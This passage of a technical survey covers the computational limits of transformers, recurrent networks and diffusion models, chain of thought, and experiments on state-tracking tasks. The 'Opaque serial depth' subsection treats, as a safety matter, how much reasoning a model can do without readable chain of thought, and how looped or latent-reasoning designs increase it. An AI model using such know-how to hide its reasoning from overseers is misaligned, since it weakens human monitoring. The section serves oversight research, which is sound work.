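With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the two losses are 0.223 and 1.609 nats, or 0.916 on average. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats.

Suppose both predictors are within ε of the bounded optimum and the family contains their average. The average cannot have a loss below the bounded optimum, so the expected saving from averaging is at most ε, and the expected value of (a − b)² is at most 8ε. For ε = 0.001 nats, the two probabilities typically differ by no more than about 0.09. This bound covers only contexts and tokens that occur, so the predictors may still disagree about texts that the source never produces.

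Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, develop this argument for squared error, where the saving equals a quarter of the mean squared difference exactly. They also cover families that do not contain their own averages. The average of two networks with n units each may not fit into n units, but it always fits into 2n, because the two networks can run side by side. If both networks are within ε of the lowest error R(n) for their size, their mean squared difference D satisfies

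D ≤ 4(R(n) − R(2n) + ε)

The networks therefore agree if doubling their size would barely reduce the error, even if the error is large. If the error lies between 0 and 1, at most 1/α doublings can each reduce it by α or more, so at some size up to 2^(1/α), doubling reduces the error by less than α. Eaton and colleagues also consider errors that fall towards a floor in proportion to n^(−γ), with γ typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The bound on disagreement then falls at the same rate. Halving it requires networks 4 times as large if γ = 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ = 0.05.

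They extend the result to losses that are strongly convex in the whole prediction. Log loss is not, since it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Language models also compute probabilities with softmax, so a network of twice the width cannot simply average two sets of probabilities in its last step. It can, however, average the scores that go into softmax. The resulting network h gives each token a probability proportional to √(f(y|x) g(y|x)), and its loss is

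L(h) = ½(L(f) + L(g)) − E[−ln Σ √(f(y|x) g(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is 1 if f and g make identical predictions in that context and smaller otherwise. If f and g have width s and losses within ε of B(s, d), the last term is therefore at most B(s, d) − B(2s, d) + ε. Layer normalisation complicates the construction slightly, since it would rescale the two halves of the vectors together.

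As the width grows, B(s, d) falls but never goes below 0, so it converges, and the gains from further doubling shrink to zero. The same inequality applies to networks of different widths. For a fixed source and depth, near-optimal networks therefore get closer to each other as they get wider and converge to a single limit predictor on the contexts that occur.

If networks cannot be combined in this way, only a limiting loss is guaranteed. In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit state and a list of 2,000 random bits, one recurrent network can store the first thousand bits and another the last thousand. Both reach the bounded optimum of 0.5 bits, but their predictions differ on every question, because one gives the correct bit probability 1 and the other gives it 0.5. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct bit a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.415 bits, and averaging their scores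 reduces the loss to 0. Either combination needs a 2,000-bit state, which exceeds the 1,000-bit limit.

The formula also applies if f is a transformer and g a recurrent network. A hybrid can run the two side by side and average their scores, so the last term in the formula is at most the average loss of f and g minus the hybrid's bounded optimum. If the best hybrid of that size has a loss only 0.01 nats per token below the average of the two, the probabilities that f and g give to any set of next tokens differ by at most 14 percentage points on average. Two architectures can therefore have clearly different limits only if a hybrid of the two does clearly better than at least one of them.

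### Which quantity grows

The limit predictor depends on which quantities grow and in what order. If the context length is fixed and the width can grow without limit, the network can store the right prediction for every context, because there are finitely many. A transformer layer can copy every token into a separate part of one vector. If the tokens are digits, a recurrent layer can store the whole context in one number by adding each new digit to its state and dividing by 10, so 3, 1 and 4 become 0.413. A feedforward network with one unit per possible context can then look up the prediction.

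In this limit, every architecture family that can gather the whole context this way approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor. A network that sees only a window of recent tokens is an exception. The required width is enormous, however, because there are about 6 × 10^17 words of ten elements of A5.

The circuit limits appear when the text length n grows while the depth stays at d and the width stays below n^k. The exponent k and the depth d may increase only after n has gone to infinity. The order matters because at any fixed length, a large enough k allows a complete lookup table. For words of 20 elements of A5, 20^k exceeds the number of possible words once k reaches 28.

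The table gives the lowest loss in nats for a transformer that predicts the product of a random word over A5 and for a recurrent network that returns one bit from a random list. The last three rows assume log precision and long texts.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Transformer, A5 product | Recurrent network, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Length and depth | 0 | 0 |
| Length | Width and depth | 4.09, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0.69 |
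| Length, and width as a power of it | Depth | 4.09, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0 |
| Length, and depth in proportion to log n | Width | 0 | 0.69 |

Extra depth helps the transformer because each layer can carry out one level of the multiplication tree. It does not help the recurrent network much, since log n layers with about log n bits each can store only about (log n)² bits. Extra width helps the recurrent network, because a state of n numbers can store the whole list. It does not help the transformer much, because fixed-depth transformers of any polynomial width are still in TC0.

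Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of layers as a constant and do not count context length among a transformer's parameters, because in theory a transformer accepts inputs of any length. They add that a real model's context window is large but fixed, for example 256k tokens. A training corpus is also fixed, and very long texts are rare in it. Wide enough networks of fixed depth can handle all contexts up to any given length, and the contexts beyond that length contribute less to the loss as the length increases. As width grows without limit, architectures trained on a fixed corpus therefore differ only in how quickly they can approach the Bayes-optimal predictor. Their limits can differ only if the texts get longer as the networks get larger.

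### The argument for different limits

The claim that an architecture has its own limit, worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor, rests on six premises:

1. The family's networks compute only functions in some class, such as TC0.
2. Predicting the source's next token sometimes requires a function outside that class.
3. Functions in the class do badly on these tokens on average, and not just in the worst case.
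4. These tokens keep a fixed share of the text as texts get longer.
5. Depth does not grow with the length of the text.
6. Training finds networks close to the bounded optimum.

The upper bound in the first premise is fairly secure, even if real chips do not compute as the proofs assume. Li and colleagues' model rounds after every addition, as chips do, and it puts constant-precision transformers in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. The main open case is log-precision floating-point numbers. The bound may be too loose, since ordinary transformers without blank tokens probably cannot compute everything in TC0. The best predictor they can reach may therefore be worse than the best TC0 predictor.

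It is less certain that text contains problems outside TC0. Writers seldom expect readers to combine hundreds of updates without a reminder of the current state, and a reminder makes the problem easy. Code is the best counterexample, since following a long series of swaps among five variables is the S5 word problem. Merrill, Li and colleagues claim only that problems like deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, or computing the reward in a Markov decision process (a model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results), could conceivably arise in predicting natural text. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers cannot solve either problem for all lengths.

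For the third premise, the previous section's argument covers only uniformly random words over A5, and real updates are not uniformly random. When a program reassigns a variable or a story moves to a new scene, the change acts like a reset. How much resets help depends on how long the stretches between them are. With a constant rate of resets, as in the earlier example, each added layer of the tree squares the small chance of failure. But if the share of stretches longer than k updates is 1/k, each added layer only halves the failures, and 10 layers still miss about one stretch in 1,000. The premise would therefore hold for a source with many long stretches but not for one with a constant rate of resets.

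The fourth premise conflicts with the second. One question after n shuffles adds at most 4.09/n nats per token, which vanishes as n grows. Asking after every few shuffles would increase the share of questions, but each answer would reveal part of the current state and shorten the next problem. The text would have to ask many questions whose answers help little with one another, such as questions about the products of many different stretches of the same long word. Such texts are possible but look artificial. If the share of hard tokens shrinks to zero, the two families have the same limit in average log loss, even though their predictions on the hard tokens stay different. Measuring the loss on those tokens alone would still reveal the difference.

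The fifth premise is a choice by developers. Doubling the length of a text adds only one level to the tree, so a modest increase in depth as models get larger is enough to avoid the S5 limit. The theorem still applies to any single transformer on sufficiently long texts, because its number of layers is fixed, and to any family of transformers that grows only in width.

Gradient descent may end far from the best network of its size. Trained networks could then differ between architectures because of what they learn, even if their bounded optima are equal, and we could not conclude that they converge to their family's limit predictor. It is easier to show only that two architectures lead to different predictors. The bounded optimum sets a floor on loss that no training can get below, so it is enough that a trained network of the stronger family gets below the weaker family's floor. Merrill,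 Li and colleagues advise making architectures as expressive as possible while keeping them trainable and scalable, and relying on the optimiser to find the right fit. They cite recent work suggesting that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, which keeps expressive models from overfitting. This bias does not guarantee that training finds a particular algorithm, such as a tree of shuffles.

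### The finite-length objection

Even if all six premises hold, the limit may not matter at any realistic length. Liu and colleagues' construction takes one small layer per level of the multiplication tree. A context window of 256k tokens needs 18 levels and a million tokens need about 20, and many language models have more layers than that. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and its original input limit of 2,048 tokens would need only 11 levels. The shuffles do not have to be adjacent, because tokens that change nothing can count as the identity. A few more layers can read the instructions, which would still leave GPT-3 plenty of room for other computations.

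Width can replace some of the depth. If each layer multiplies elements of A5 in groups of four, a product of a million elements needs only 10 layers, but each layer needs a lookup table with 60⁴ (about 13 million) entries.

The same objection applies to the recall bound. In Merrill, Li and colleagues' model, the state of a recurrent layer can hold more tokens than most texts contain. At the length of most texts, no one has proven that a deep transformer or a recurrent network with a large state must have a loss above the Bayes-optimal loss on the examples that separate the two families asymptotically.

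One objection is that the five-cup example is unusually small. The tree combines functions on the set of states, and the tables for these functions get large quickly. A program with 20 yes-or-no flags that can affect each other in any way has about a million possible states, so a single update may need a table with about a million entries. A nonlinear recurrent network needs only 20 bits to store the current state. Many updates, including shuffles, have a structure that allows a shorter description, so this comparison does not prove that every transformer would need such large tables. It does suggest that the number of possible states may matter more in practice than the length of the text.

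The other reply is that a small loss floor at infinite length can become a difference in the resources needed to reach a given loss at finite length. A 7-layer transformer can multiply 128 shuffles with the tree, but for 1,024 it needs more layers or a larger table. One linear recurrent layer with suitable matrices can multiply either number. The circuit theorems don't quantify this difference, because their constants are unknown and they don't give bounds for any particular length.

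The final table therefore describes only the asymptotic case, with fixed depth, fixed width, log precision and a single pass through the network. "Candidate" means that the limit is an upper bound on what the family can do, and that no one has shown the family reaches it.

| Family | Candidate limit | A source on which it falls short of the Bayes-optimal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Best predictor in TC0 | A5 products, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
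| S4 and Mamba | Best predictor in TC0 that reads the text once with about log n bits of state | Recall (proved); A5 products, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, RWKV-7 | Best predictor in PNC1 that reads the text once with about log n bits of state | Recall (proved) |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Best predictor that reads the text once with about log n bits of state | Recall (proved) |
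| Hybrid of attention and DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Best predictor in PNC1 | Simulating a polynomial-time program, if PNC1 ≠ P |
| Any of these, with fixed text length and unlimited width and precision | Bayes-optimal predictor | None |

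## Chain of thought and depth that grows with the input

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that generates text makes one pass per token, and each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. The number of sequential operations can therefore grow with the length of the output, even if the number of layers is fixed.

### Writing down the state

Suppose a ball starts under the second of five cups, and the text lists four swaps: 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 5 and 1, 1 and 4. A model that answers immediately has to combine all four swaps in one pass. If it instead writes the ball's position after each swap (5, 5, 1, 4), it only has to apply one swap per token. One attention head fetches the next swap, another fetches the last position written, and the feedforward network looks up the new position in a table of 50 entries (five positions times ten possible swaps).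 The number of layers needed is the same for four swaps as for four thousand.

A deeper network can write fewer intermediate positions. Seven layers of the multiplication tree compose 128 swaps, so a network with a few more layers can follow 1,024 swaps by writing the position only eight times. Writing the position after every swap is slower, because it takes 1,024 sequential passes, whereas a ten-layer tree needs only one.

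Li and colleagues prove that for any circuit with a polynomial number of gates T(n), a transformer with a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per number and vectors of about log n entries can simulate the circuit by writing about T(n) chain-of-thought tokens. Their construction numbers the gates so that each one comes after its inputs, then writes the gates' values in that order. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values from the prompt or from the tokens already written, and the feedforward network applies the gate.

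For example, a circuit for the XOR of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives the chain 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Gate | Operation | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | NOT x₁ | 0 |
| 4 | NOT x₂ | 1 |
| 5 | x₁ AND gate 4 | 1 |
| 6 | x₂ AND gate 3 | 0 |
| 7 | gate 5 OR gate 6 | 1 |

Gate 7 is at depth 3 in the circuit, but the network needs no more layers to compute it than to compute gate 3, because the values gate 7 depends on are now part of the input.

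With polynomially many written tokens, these transformers compute exactly the functions that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can compute. This class, P/poly, contains P and also allows unrelated circuits for different input lengths, which the transformers can match because their position vectors can store a different circuit for each n. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the corresponding result for algorithms instead of stored circuits in 2024, showing that a transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm (recounted in Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, *Let Me Think!*, 2025). Conversely, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many passes of such a network in polynomial time, so the network cannot go beyond P.

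At constant precision, chain of thought provably adds power, without relying on any conjecture. A single pass stays inside AC0 if the network rounds after every addition, while a chain as long as the input is enough to recognize every regular language, including parity and the word problem for S5. At log precision, the gain on S5 depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

### Chains that are too short to help

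A chain of about log n tokens does not enlarge these classes. Li and colleagues show this with a circuit that tries every possible chain in parallel. If each token is one bit, there are 2^T chains of T tokens, or n^c when T = c log₂ n. For each candidate chain, the circuit checks whether the network would produce each token given the ones before it. Only one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. For ten tokens, the circuit checks 1,024 candidates, using about ten copies of the network for each. The depth stays constant and the size stays polynomial, so the network remains in AC0 at constant precision, and in TC0 with fixed-point numbers of about log n bits.

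Li and colleagues characterize the power of longer chains exactly. With log precision and vectors of polynomial length, a transformer that writes T tokens is as powerful as a circuit with about T + 1 gates, each of which may be a whole TC0 circuit. Each written token therefore allows one more round of TC0 computation, whose result must fit into that token.

The content of the tokens matters. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Blank tokens allow a network more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

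Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on products in S5. They compared networks that wrote out the partial products with networks that only received them as extra training labels at each position and could not read them back. The second group had the same information about the task but no additional steps, and in most runs its accuracy was about 20%, the rate of guessing a number from 1 to 5. The networks with a chain learned the task. To score them, Li and colleagues supplied a correct chain as input and counted a success only if the network predicted every token of it. Shallow networks with the extra labels could compute sums modulo 7, which are in TC0, at moderate lengths, although a chain still helped.

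### One long chain and many short ones

A model could also use its extra computation to run many short chains and take a vote. Mirtaheri and colleagues study when this is a poor substitute for one long chain. In their task, the input lists the edges of a graph in random order, followed by a starting vertex and two targets. The graph has two identical parts with no edge between them, and the model must decide which target is in the same part as the starting vertex.

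Their first theorem assumes that TC0 does not contain L, which follows from TC0 ≠ NC1. Under this assumption, a transformer with one polynomially long chain can solve the task, for instance by exploring the graph step by step. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length is right at most half the time, up to a term that vanishes as the graph grows. This bound holds because a TC0 circuit can simulate every short chain and take the vote with one more threshold gate.

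This theorem shows that more than polynomially many short chains would be necessary, which is weaker than the exponential gap in the paper's full title. The exponential gap comes from a simplified model of computation in which an algorithm starts at the given vertex and each query returns the neighbours of a vertex already revealed. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a transformer's chain can do no more than such an algorithm can with a number of queries proportional to the chain's length. They motivate the assumption by transformers' known difficulties with multi-step lookups, but say that it has no direct theoretical backing.

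The hard graphs for this model are rows of d junctions, where two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l. From a junction, the algorithm cannot tell which path is shorter. For any δ between 0 and 1, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove two bounds:

- With (1 + δ) · 2ld queries, some algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−δ²d/2).
- With at most (1 − δ) · 1.5ld queries, every algorithm succeeds with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−0.75δ²d).

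With d = 400, l = 10 and δ = 0.2, the shortest route to the target has 4,000 steps. A chain of 9,600 queries succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A chain of 4,800 queries is still longer than the shortest route, but its accuracy is at most 0.0006 percentage points above 50%. Raising that accuracy to two thirds by majority vote would take more than a billion such chains.

Experiments on similar graphs also show that a chain helps only if each token is easy to predict from those before it. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write either the shortest path to the target or the full record of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backtracks. On graphs with five junctions, the search model always found a valid route. The shortest-path model never did, because it could not look far enough ahead in one pass to choose the right path at a junction.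 Its success rate across graph sizes matched random guessing at every junction, which succeeds 1 time in 768 with five junctions.

Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. On a small graph, they did no better than chance without a chain of thought and needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better. Once the chain was long enough, adding more chains improved results more efficiently than lengthening them, so length helps more only up to a point that depends on the problem.

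### More layers for longer texts

Depth can also grow with the input inside a single pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to log n can recognise every regular language and decide whether a graph connects two vertices. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can do neither. The multiplication tree already handled finite automata with log n layers, but its network could differ from one input length to the next. The 2025 theorem holds for highly uniform networks, whose design hardly changes with the length.

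The doubling trick for a product of shuffles also works for graph connectivity. The standard parallel algorithm starts by storing, for each pair of vertices, whether a path of at most one edge joins them. In each round, it connects vertices u and v if some vertex w is already connected to both. This doubles the maximum length of the paths covered, so ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 edges. The algorithm needs space for every pair of vertices, which blank tokens could provide.

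A constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate each transformer layer, so a transformer with about log n layers can solve only problems in TC1, the class that polynomial-size threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. TC1 contains L and lies inside P, and most complexity theorists expect it to be smaller than P. A polynomially long chain of thought therefore probably lets a transformer solve more problems than logarithmic depth does.

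A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can get deeper without more parameters. The multiplication tree can work this way if each position also stores a pointer, initially to the previous position. In each round, the position composes its function with the one at the position it points to, then copies that position's pointer, which doubles the distance its own pointer reaches. Every round performs the same operation, so one set of weights is enough. The model can run more rounds for longer texts, so even a single trained network no longer has fixed depth.

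Several recent designs reuse layers or feed their results back. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 looped transformer by Jonas Geiping and colleagues. They note that looping alone need not make a model deeper, since 60 layers run twice have the same depth as 120 layers run once. In one variant, layers at different depths share their stored keys and values, so the last round at one token can influence the first round at the next. The longest path of computation then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as in a nonlinear recurrent network. COCONUT, a 2024 method by Shibo Hao and colleagues, replaces written reasoning by feeding the network's final vector back into its first layer. Sheffield and colleagues also mention reports that OpenAI's Astra model has a looped design, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub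 Pachocki, has said only that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models also reuse one network many times. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the network's task is to compute the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy point should move to become more probable. Liu (2025) proves in *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* that, under strict conditions, many denoising steps do not act like a chain of thought.

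The theorem concerns a model that generates the next token by denoising a point in d-dimensional space. It assumes that the network computes the score function of some distribution exactly, that one pass is in TC0, and that the right token is more probable than every other by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, the problem the model solves is in TC0. The proof uses a known convergence theorem that bounds the error after T steps by a constant times d(log T)³/T. The number of steps needed for a fixed accuracy therefore depends on d but not on the context length n. A constant number of TC0 passes is still in TC0, and a vote over many samples with fixed random numbers removes the randomness.

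These conditions leave out most practical diffusion models. If the model denoises a whole text at once, d grows with the length of the text, and so does the bound on the number of steps. A trained network also only approximates the score function, which adds an error term to the convergence theorem. That term grows with T, so the proof fails. Liu conjectures that the limit still holds for good approximations.

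Liu proves the opposite result, that "bad" diffusion is Turing-complete, by letting the network compute any smooth force field instead of a score function. The field in the construction steers a point through grooves, and the point's position encodes the registers and current instruction of a counter machine. This simple computer adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from whole numbers and checks whether they are zero, and it can compute anything a Turing machine can. The construction needs unbounded coordinates and as many steps as the program takes. It does not show that a slightly inaccurate diffusion model gains any computational power.

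### Opaque serial depth

AI safety researchers measure how much sequential computation a model can do without writing anything down, because people can read and check a written chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through the model's circuit that contains no interpretable step, such as a written token. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 to 11,662. With more powerful gates, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the smallest of these models, and at most 17,000 for any open model that reasons in text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B and 608,016 for a diffusion version of it with 48 denoising steps. The diffusion model's figure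 falls to 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between steps. The papers count depth differently, so only figures from the same paper are comparable.

Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and S tokens as L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17). With 40 layers and 4,096 entries, the estimate is 3,000 for 1,024 tokens and 3,400 for a million. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the depth of a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text. This applies to nonlinear recurrent networks, but Mamba and DeltaNet can be computed with a parallel scan, so Sheffield and colleagues find them only moderately deeper than transformers. A chain of 1,000 reasoning steps that are not written out, as in COCONUT, would multiply the depth by 1,000.

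### Predictor, chain and policy

Architectures may or may not still differ when they use a chain of thought, depending on whether we compare the probabilities a network gives in a single pass, the answers it can reach by sampling a chain, or its trained policy, meaning the kind of chains it tends to produce after training.

When models sample a chain of thought, much of the gap between transformers and stronger recurrent networks disappears. A transformer that writes out the state can track five cups as reliably as DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, though it needs more forward passes. A hybrid gains as much from a long chain as a transformer does, because attention lets both reread the prompt at every step.

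Recurrent networks cannot reread the prompt. Everything they generate after it depends only on their state, so a chain of thought cannot recover information the state has lost, and the limit on recall remains.

The same argument applies to Mamba on shuffles. With fixed width and log precision, its state at the end of the prompt has O(log n) bits, which a TC0 circuit can compute. If the model always writes its most probable token, these bits determine the whole chain and the final answer, so a table of polynomial size can replace the chain. Mamba therefore cannot solve the S5 word problem unless TC0 = NC1, even with an unlimited chain after the prompt. It could solve the problem if the text gave the state after each swap, or if the swaps arrived one at a time and the model could write between them.

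The table's entries apply to models that have fixed depth and width, use log precision, and read the prompt once before writing. As before, entries marked "conditional" hold if TC0 ≠ NC1.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 word problem, one pass | Cannot (conditional) | Cannot (conditional) | Can |
| S5 word problem, long chain | Can | Cannot (conditional) | Can |
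| Recall, one pass | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
| Recall, long chain | Can | Cannot | Cannot |
| Every problem in P, one pass | Cannot (conditional) | Cannot | Cannot |
| Every problem in P, long chain | Can | Cannot | Cannot |

The theorems prove only that a useful chain exists, and a trained policy still has to find one. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a transformer trained to write direct paths through graphs with three junctions, then repeatedly retrained it on its own chains that reached the target. After four rounds, its share of valid chains had risen from 21% to 92%, and the chains were longer and included backtracking, which was absent from the original training data. Two networks that can produce the same chains can therefore have different policies because of their training.

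Good policies also need not converge as good predictors do, because averaging policies doesn't increase a reward for correct answers. Suppose one policy writes the state after every swap, another writes it after every second swap, and both are always right. Choosing between them at random is also always right, so it earns the same reward. The idea of a single limit predictor therefore does not carry over to policies trained on rewards.

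Chain of thought does not change the differences between families in single-pass predictions, which are what the usual log loss on a text scores. A predictor could instead generate chains of thought before every token and average its predictions over them. If its chains found the right product in A5 90% of the time and were confidently wrong otherwise, its loss on the answer would be 0.105 nats, compared with 4.09 for a single pass in TC0 on long words. But it would have to generate these chains for every token in the text.

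If a text shows its intermediate steps, a network can predict all of them in parallel during training, as with program traces that list the variables after every line. But much text omits the steps. A textbook may print only the solution to an exercise, and a program's log may show a variable's final value after hundreds of unrecorded updates. The network has to predict such a token in one pass, even if it could work out the answer by writing the steps.

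## What trained networks learn on state-tracking tasks

Tracking state in a single pass may help a network predict text, but training still has to find weights that do it. Researchers test this by training small networks on shuffles, short programs and matrix products. If a network succeeds, suitable weights exist at its size and training can find them. If it fails, either such weights don't exist or training missed them. In both cases, the experiment covers only some input lengths.

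### Three groups of sixty elements

Merrill and colleagues trained networks on the word problems of A5, A4 × Z5 and Z60. After each element of a word, the network had to output the product of all the elements so far. It did not receive its earlier outputs as input, so it could not use them as a chain of thought, but having a label at every position made the task easier to learn. The training data always included all 3,600 pairs of elements, so it covered the whole multiplication table.

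For each word length, the experiments measured the smallest number of layers that got more than 90% of the test words right, where a word counted as right only if all its labels were. This is a demanding test because, if errors were independent, reaching 90% on words of 20 elements would take about 99.5% accuracy on each label.

Two designs passed with a single layer at every length tested, for all three groups: a nonlinear recurrent network and the variant of S4 in which each token selects its own full transition matrix. Merrill and colleagues initialized the S4 variant's matrices close to the identity, so at the start of training the layer passed its state on almost unchanged.

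Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer words over A5, as the theory predicts, but also for longer words over A4 × Z5, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggest that either these architectures cannot represent a constant-depth solution, since each probably covers only part of TC0, or they can but training does not find it.

For transformers, the second explanation seems more likely. The shortcut constructions for solvable groups give a transformer of constant depth for A4 × Z5, although its feedforward network gets wider as words get longer. For Mamba, the first explanation is right for sufficiently long words. A4 × Z5 contains elements that undo themselves, so its word problem includes parity, which Mamba cannot compute at every length if its numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point. However, the word problem of Z60 also includes parity, because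 a turn by 30 positions undoes itself, and Merrill and colleagues report growing depth only for the two non-commutative groups. Their words were apparently too short for the parity limit to matter.

On both non-commutative groups, the transformer needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more. All three architectures are confined to TC0, so the circuit bounds do not explain this difference.

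### Variables in a Python program

Merrill, Li and colleagues presented state tracking as code. Each program assigns the numbers 0 to 4 to five variables, updates them n times and ends with a query for the value of one variable. During training, extra lines revealed parts of the state along the way. All networks had four layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The programs grew from 8 to 64 updates over the course of training, so programs with 128 updates tested whether the networks had learned a method that also works on longer programs.

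The table gives accuracy on the final answer in percent. Guessing gives 20%.

| Updates | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 17 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 23 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| 64 | 20 | 100 | 21 | 100 | 96 |
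| 128 | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |

Each figure comes from 256 programs, so values between 17% and 23% do not differ reliably from guessing.

Removing negative eigenvalues is the experiment's cleanest test of the theory because it changes nothing else in the network. Without them, Gated DeltaNet still follows 16 updates almost perfectly but fails on longer programs, which is consistent with the theorem that such a layer cannot swap two entries of its state. The failure is gradual because a few layers can still store enough about a short program to answer without a true swap.

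The theory explains the transformer's failure less well. The multiplication tree needs two layers for four updates and three for eight, so a four-layer transformer can handle four updates with two layers left for reading the code. It answered only 51% of four-update programs correctly. Circuit complexity does not rule out a solution at this depth, so training must have failed to find it.

The way Merrill, Li and colleagues chose their runs may also make the transformer look worse on short programs. They tried ten combinations of learning rate and schedule for each architecture and reported the run with the best accuracy on the longest programs. No transformer exceeded about 23% on those programs, so chance probably decided which transformer run they reported, and another may have done better on programs with four or eight updates. The curriculum also included no programs as short as four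 updates.

In the same experiments, the transformer's accuracy on state-based recall was 74% with 16 or 32 bits and as many swaps, where guessing gives 50%. Most of that gain over guessing is possible without tracking the pointers. A network that looks up the bits at all five original pointers and answers with the more common value is correct about 70% of the time. At 128 swaps the transformer's accuracy was 54%, so the reported run did worse than this method would.

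The recurrent network without attention solved state-based recall perfectly up to 32 bits, but its accuracy fell to 78% at 64 bits and 64% at 128 bits, much as it did in plain recall.

### Occasional print statements

A language model does not usually get a label after every state update. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, therefore trained networks to predict the next token in transcripts of a Python session, where commands rearrange five variables and an occasional print statement shows the value of one. Only the printed values require knowledge of the state to predict. Printing all five variables would make the task trivial, because the network could ignore everything before the last print.

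The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer with about 0.6 billion parameters, on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as prints became less frequent, from one after every command to one after every fourth. When the commands rearranged all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

The second experiment compared three 18-layer networks trained from scratch: a transformer, DeltaNet with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Training had four stages of 15,000 sessions each, progressing from 8 commands with a print after every one to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. Only the DeltaNet that allowed negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables reliably. It did so with all five random seeds and remained accurate on sessions that were longer and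 had prints further apart than those in training.

An 18-layer transformer has far more depth than this task requires. The tree combines 64 permutations in six layers. Even sessions of unlimited length would need only a few more, because the prints show part of the state. To predict print(b), a network can trace the value in b backwards through the commands until it reaches an earlier print that showed this value. If each print shows a random variable, it has a 1/5 chance of showing this value, so at least one of the last 20 prints showed it in about 99% of cases. With a print after every eighth command, 20 prints span 160 commands, which the tree can combine in eight layers.

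The average-case bound for random words over A5 does not apply to these sessions, however long, because the prints act like partial resets. The experiment shows that the two designs learn very different things from the same data, but this difference would exist even if TC0 equalled NC1.

### The head that does the swapping

A DeltaNet head can swap two entries of its state only if β = 2, which gives the eigenvalue −1. Siems and colleagues checked whether their trained network uses this value by recording β for every head on a session of 512 commands with a print after every fourth.

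Many heads had β values above 1, but only one, in layer 12, consistently set β to 2. Its key vectors also spanned far fewer dimensions than those of any other head, as expected if they only had to describe swaps among five variables. Rearranging all five variables can take up to four swaps, and a head applies only one reflection per token, but a Python command consists of several tokens, so the head can apply several reflections per command.

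To test whether this head was responsible, Siems and colleagues reduced the range of β so that the eigenvalue could no longer be negative, in one head of the layer at a time. Accuracy dropped only when they did this to the suspected head. The intervention shows that tracking depends on that head's negative eigenvalue, but not how the other layers prepare the keys or read the result.

### Two algorithms for permutations

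Attention heads cannot apply a swap to a running state, so a transformer that tracks permutations needs a different algorithm. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes two candidates and the evidence inside a network that would indicate each one.

The first, the associative algorithm, is the multiplication tree. The second, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes the parity of the final arrangement, which is whether an even or an odd number of swaps produces it. Attention can count the odd permutations in a constant number of layers, and the parity rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects. A tree then computes the remaining information, which *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) calls the parity complement.

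The paper leaves open how a network would combine two parity complements, but there is a simple way. Choose one swap s, and write every odd permutation as an even permutation e followed by s. For two odd permutations, the product is

(e₁s)(e₂s) = e₁(s e₂ s)

The result is even, and to find it the network only has to rename the objects in e₂ according to s. If the first permutation is even, the network doesn't need to rename anything. Each combination therefore depends on the parity of the first permutation, which the network has already computed.

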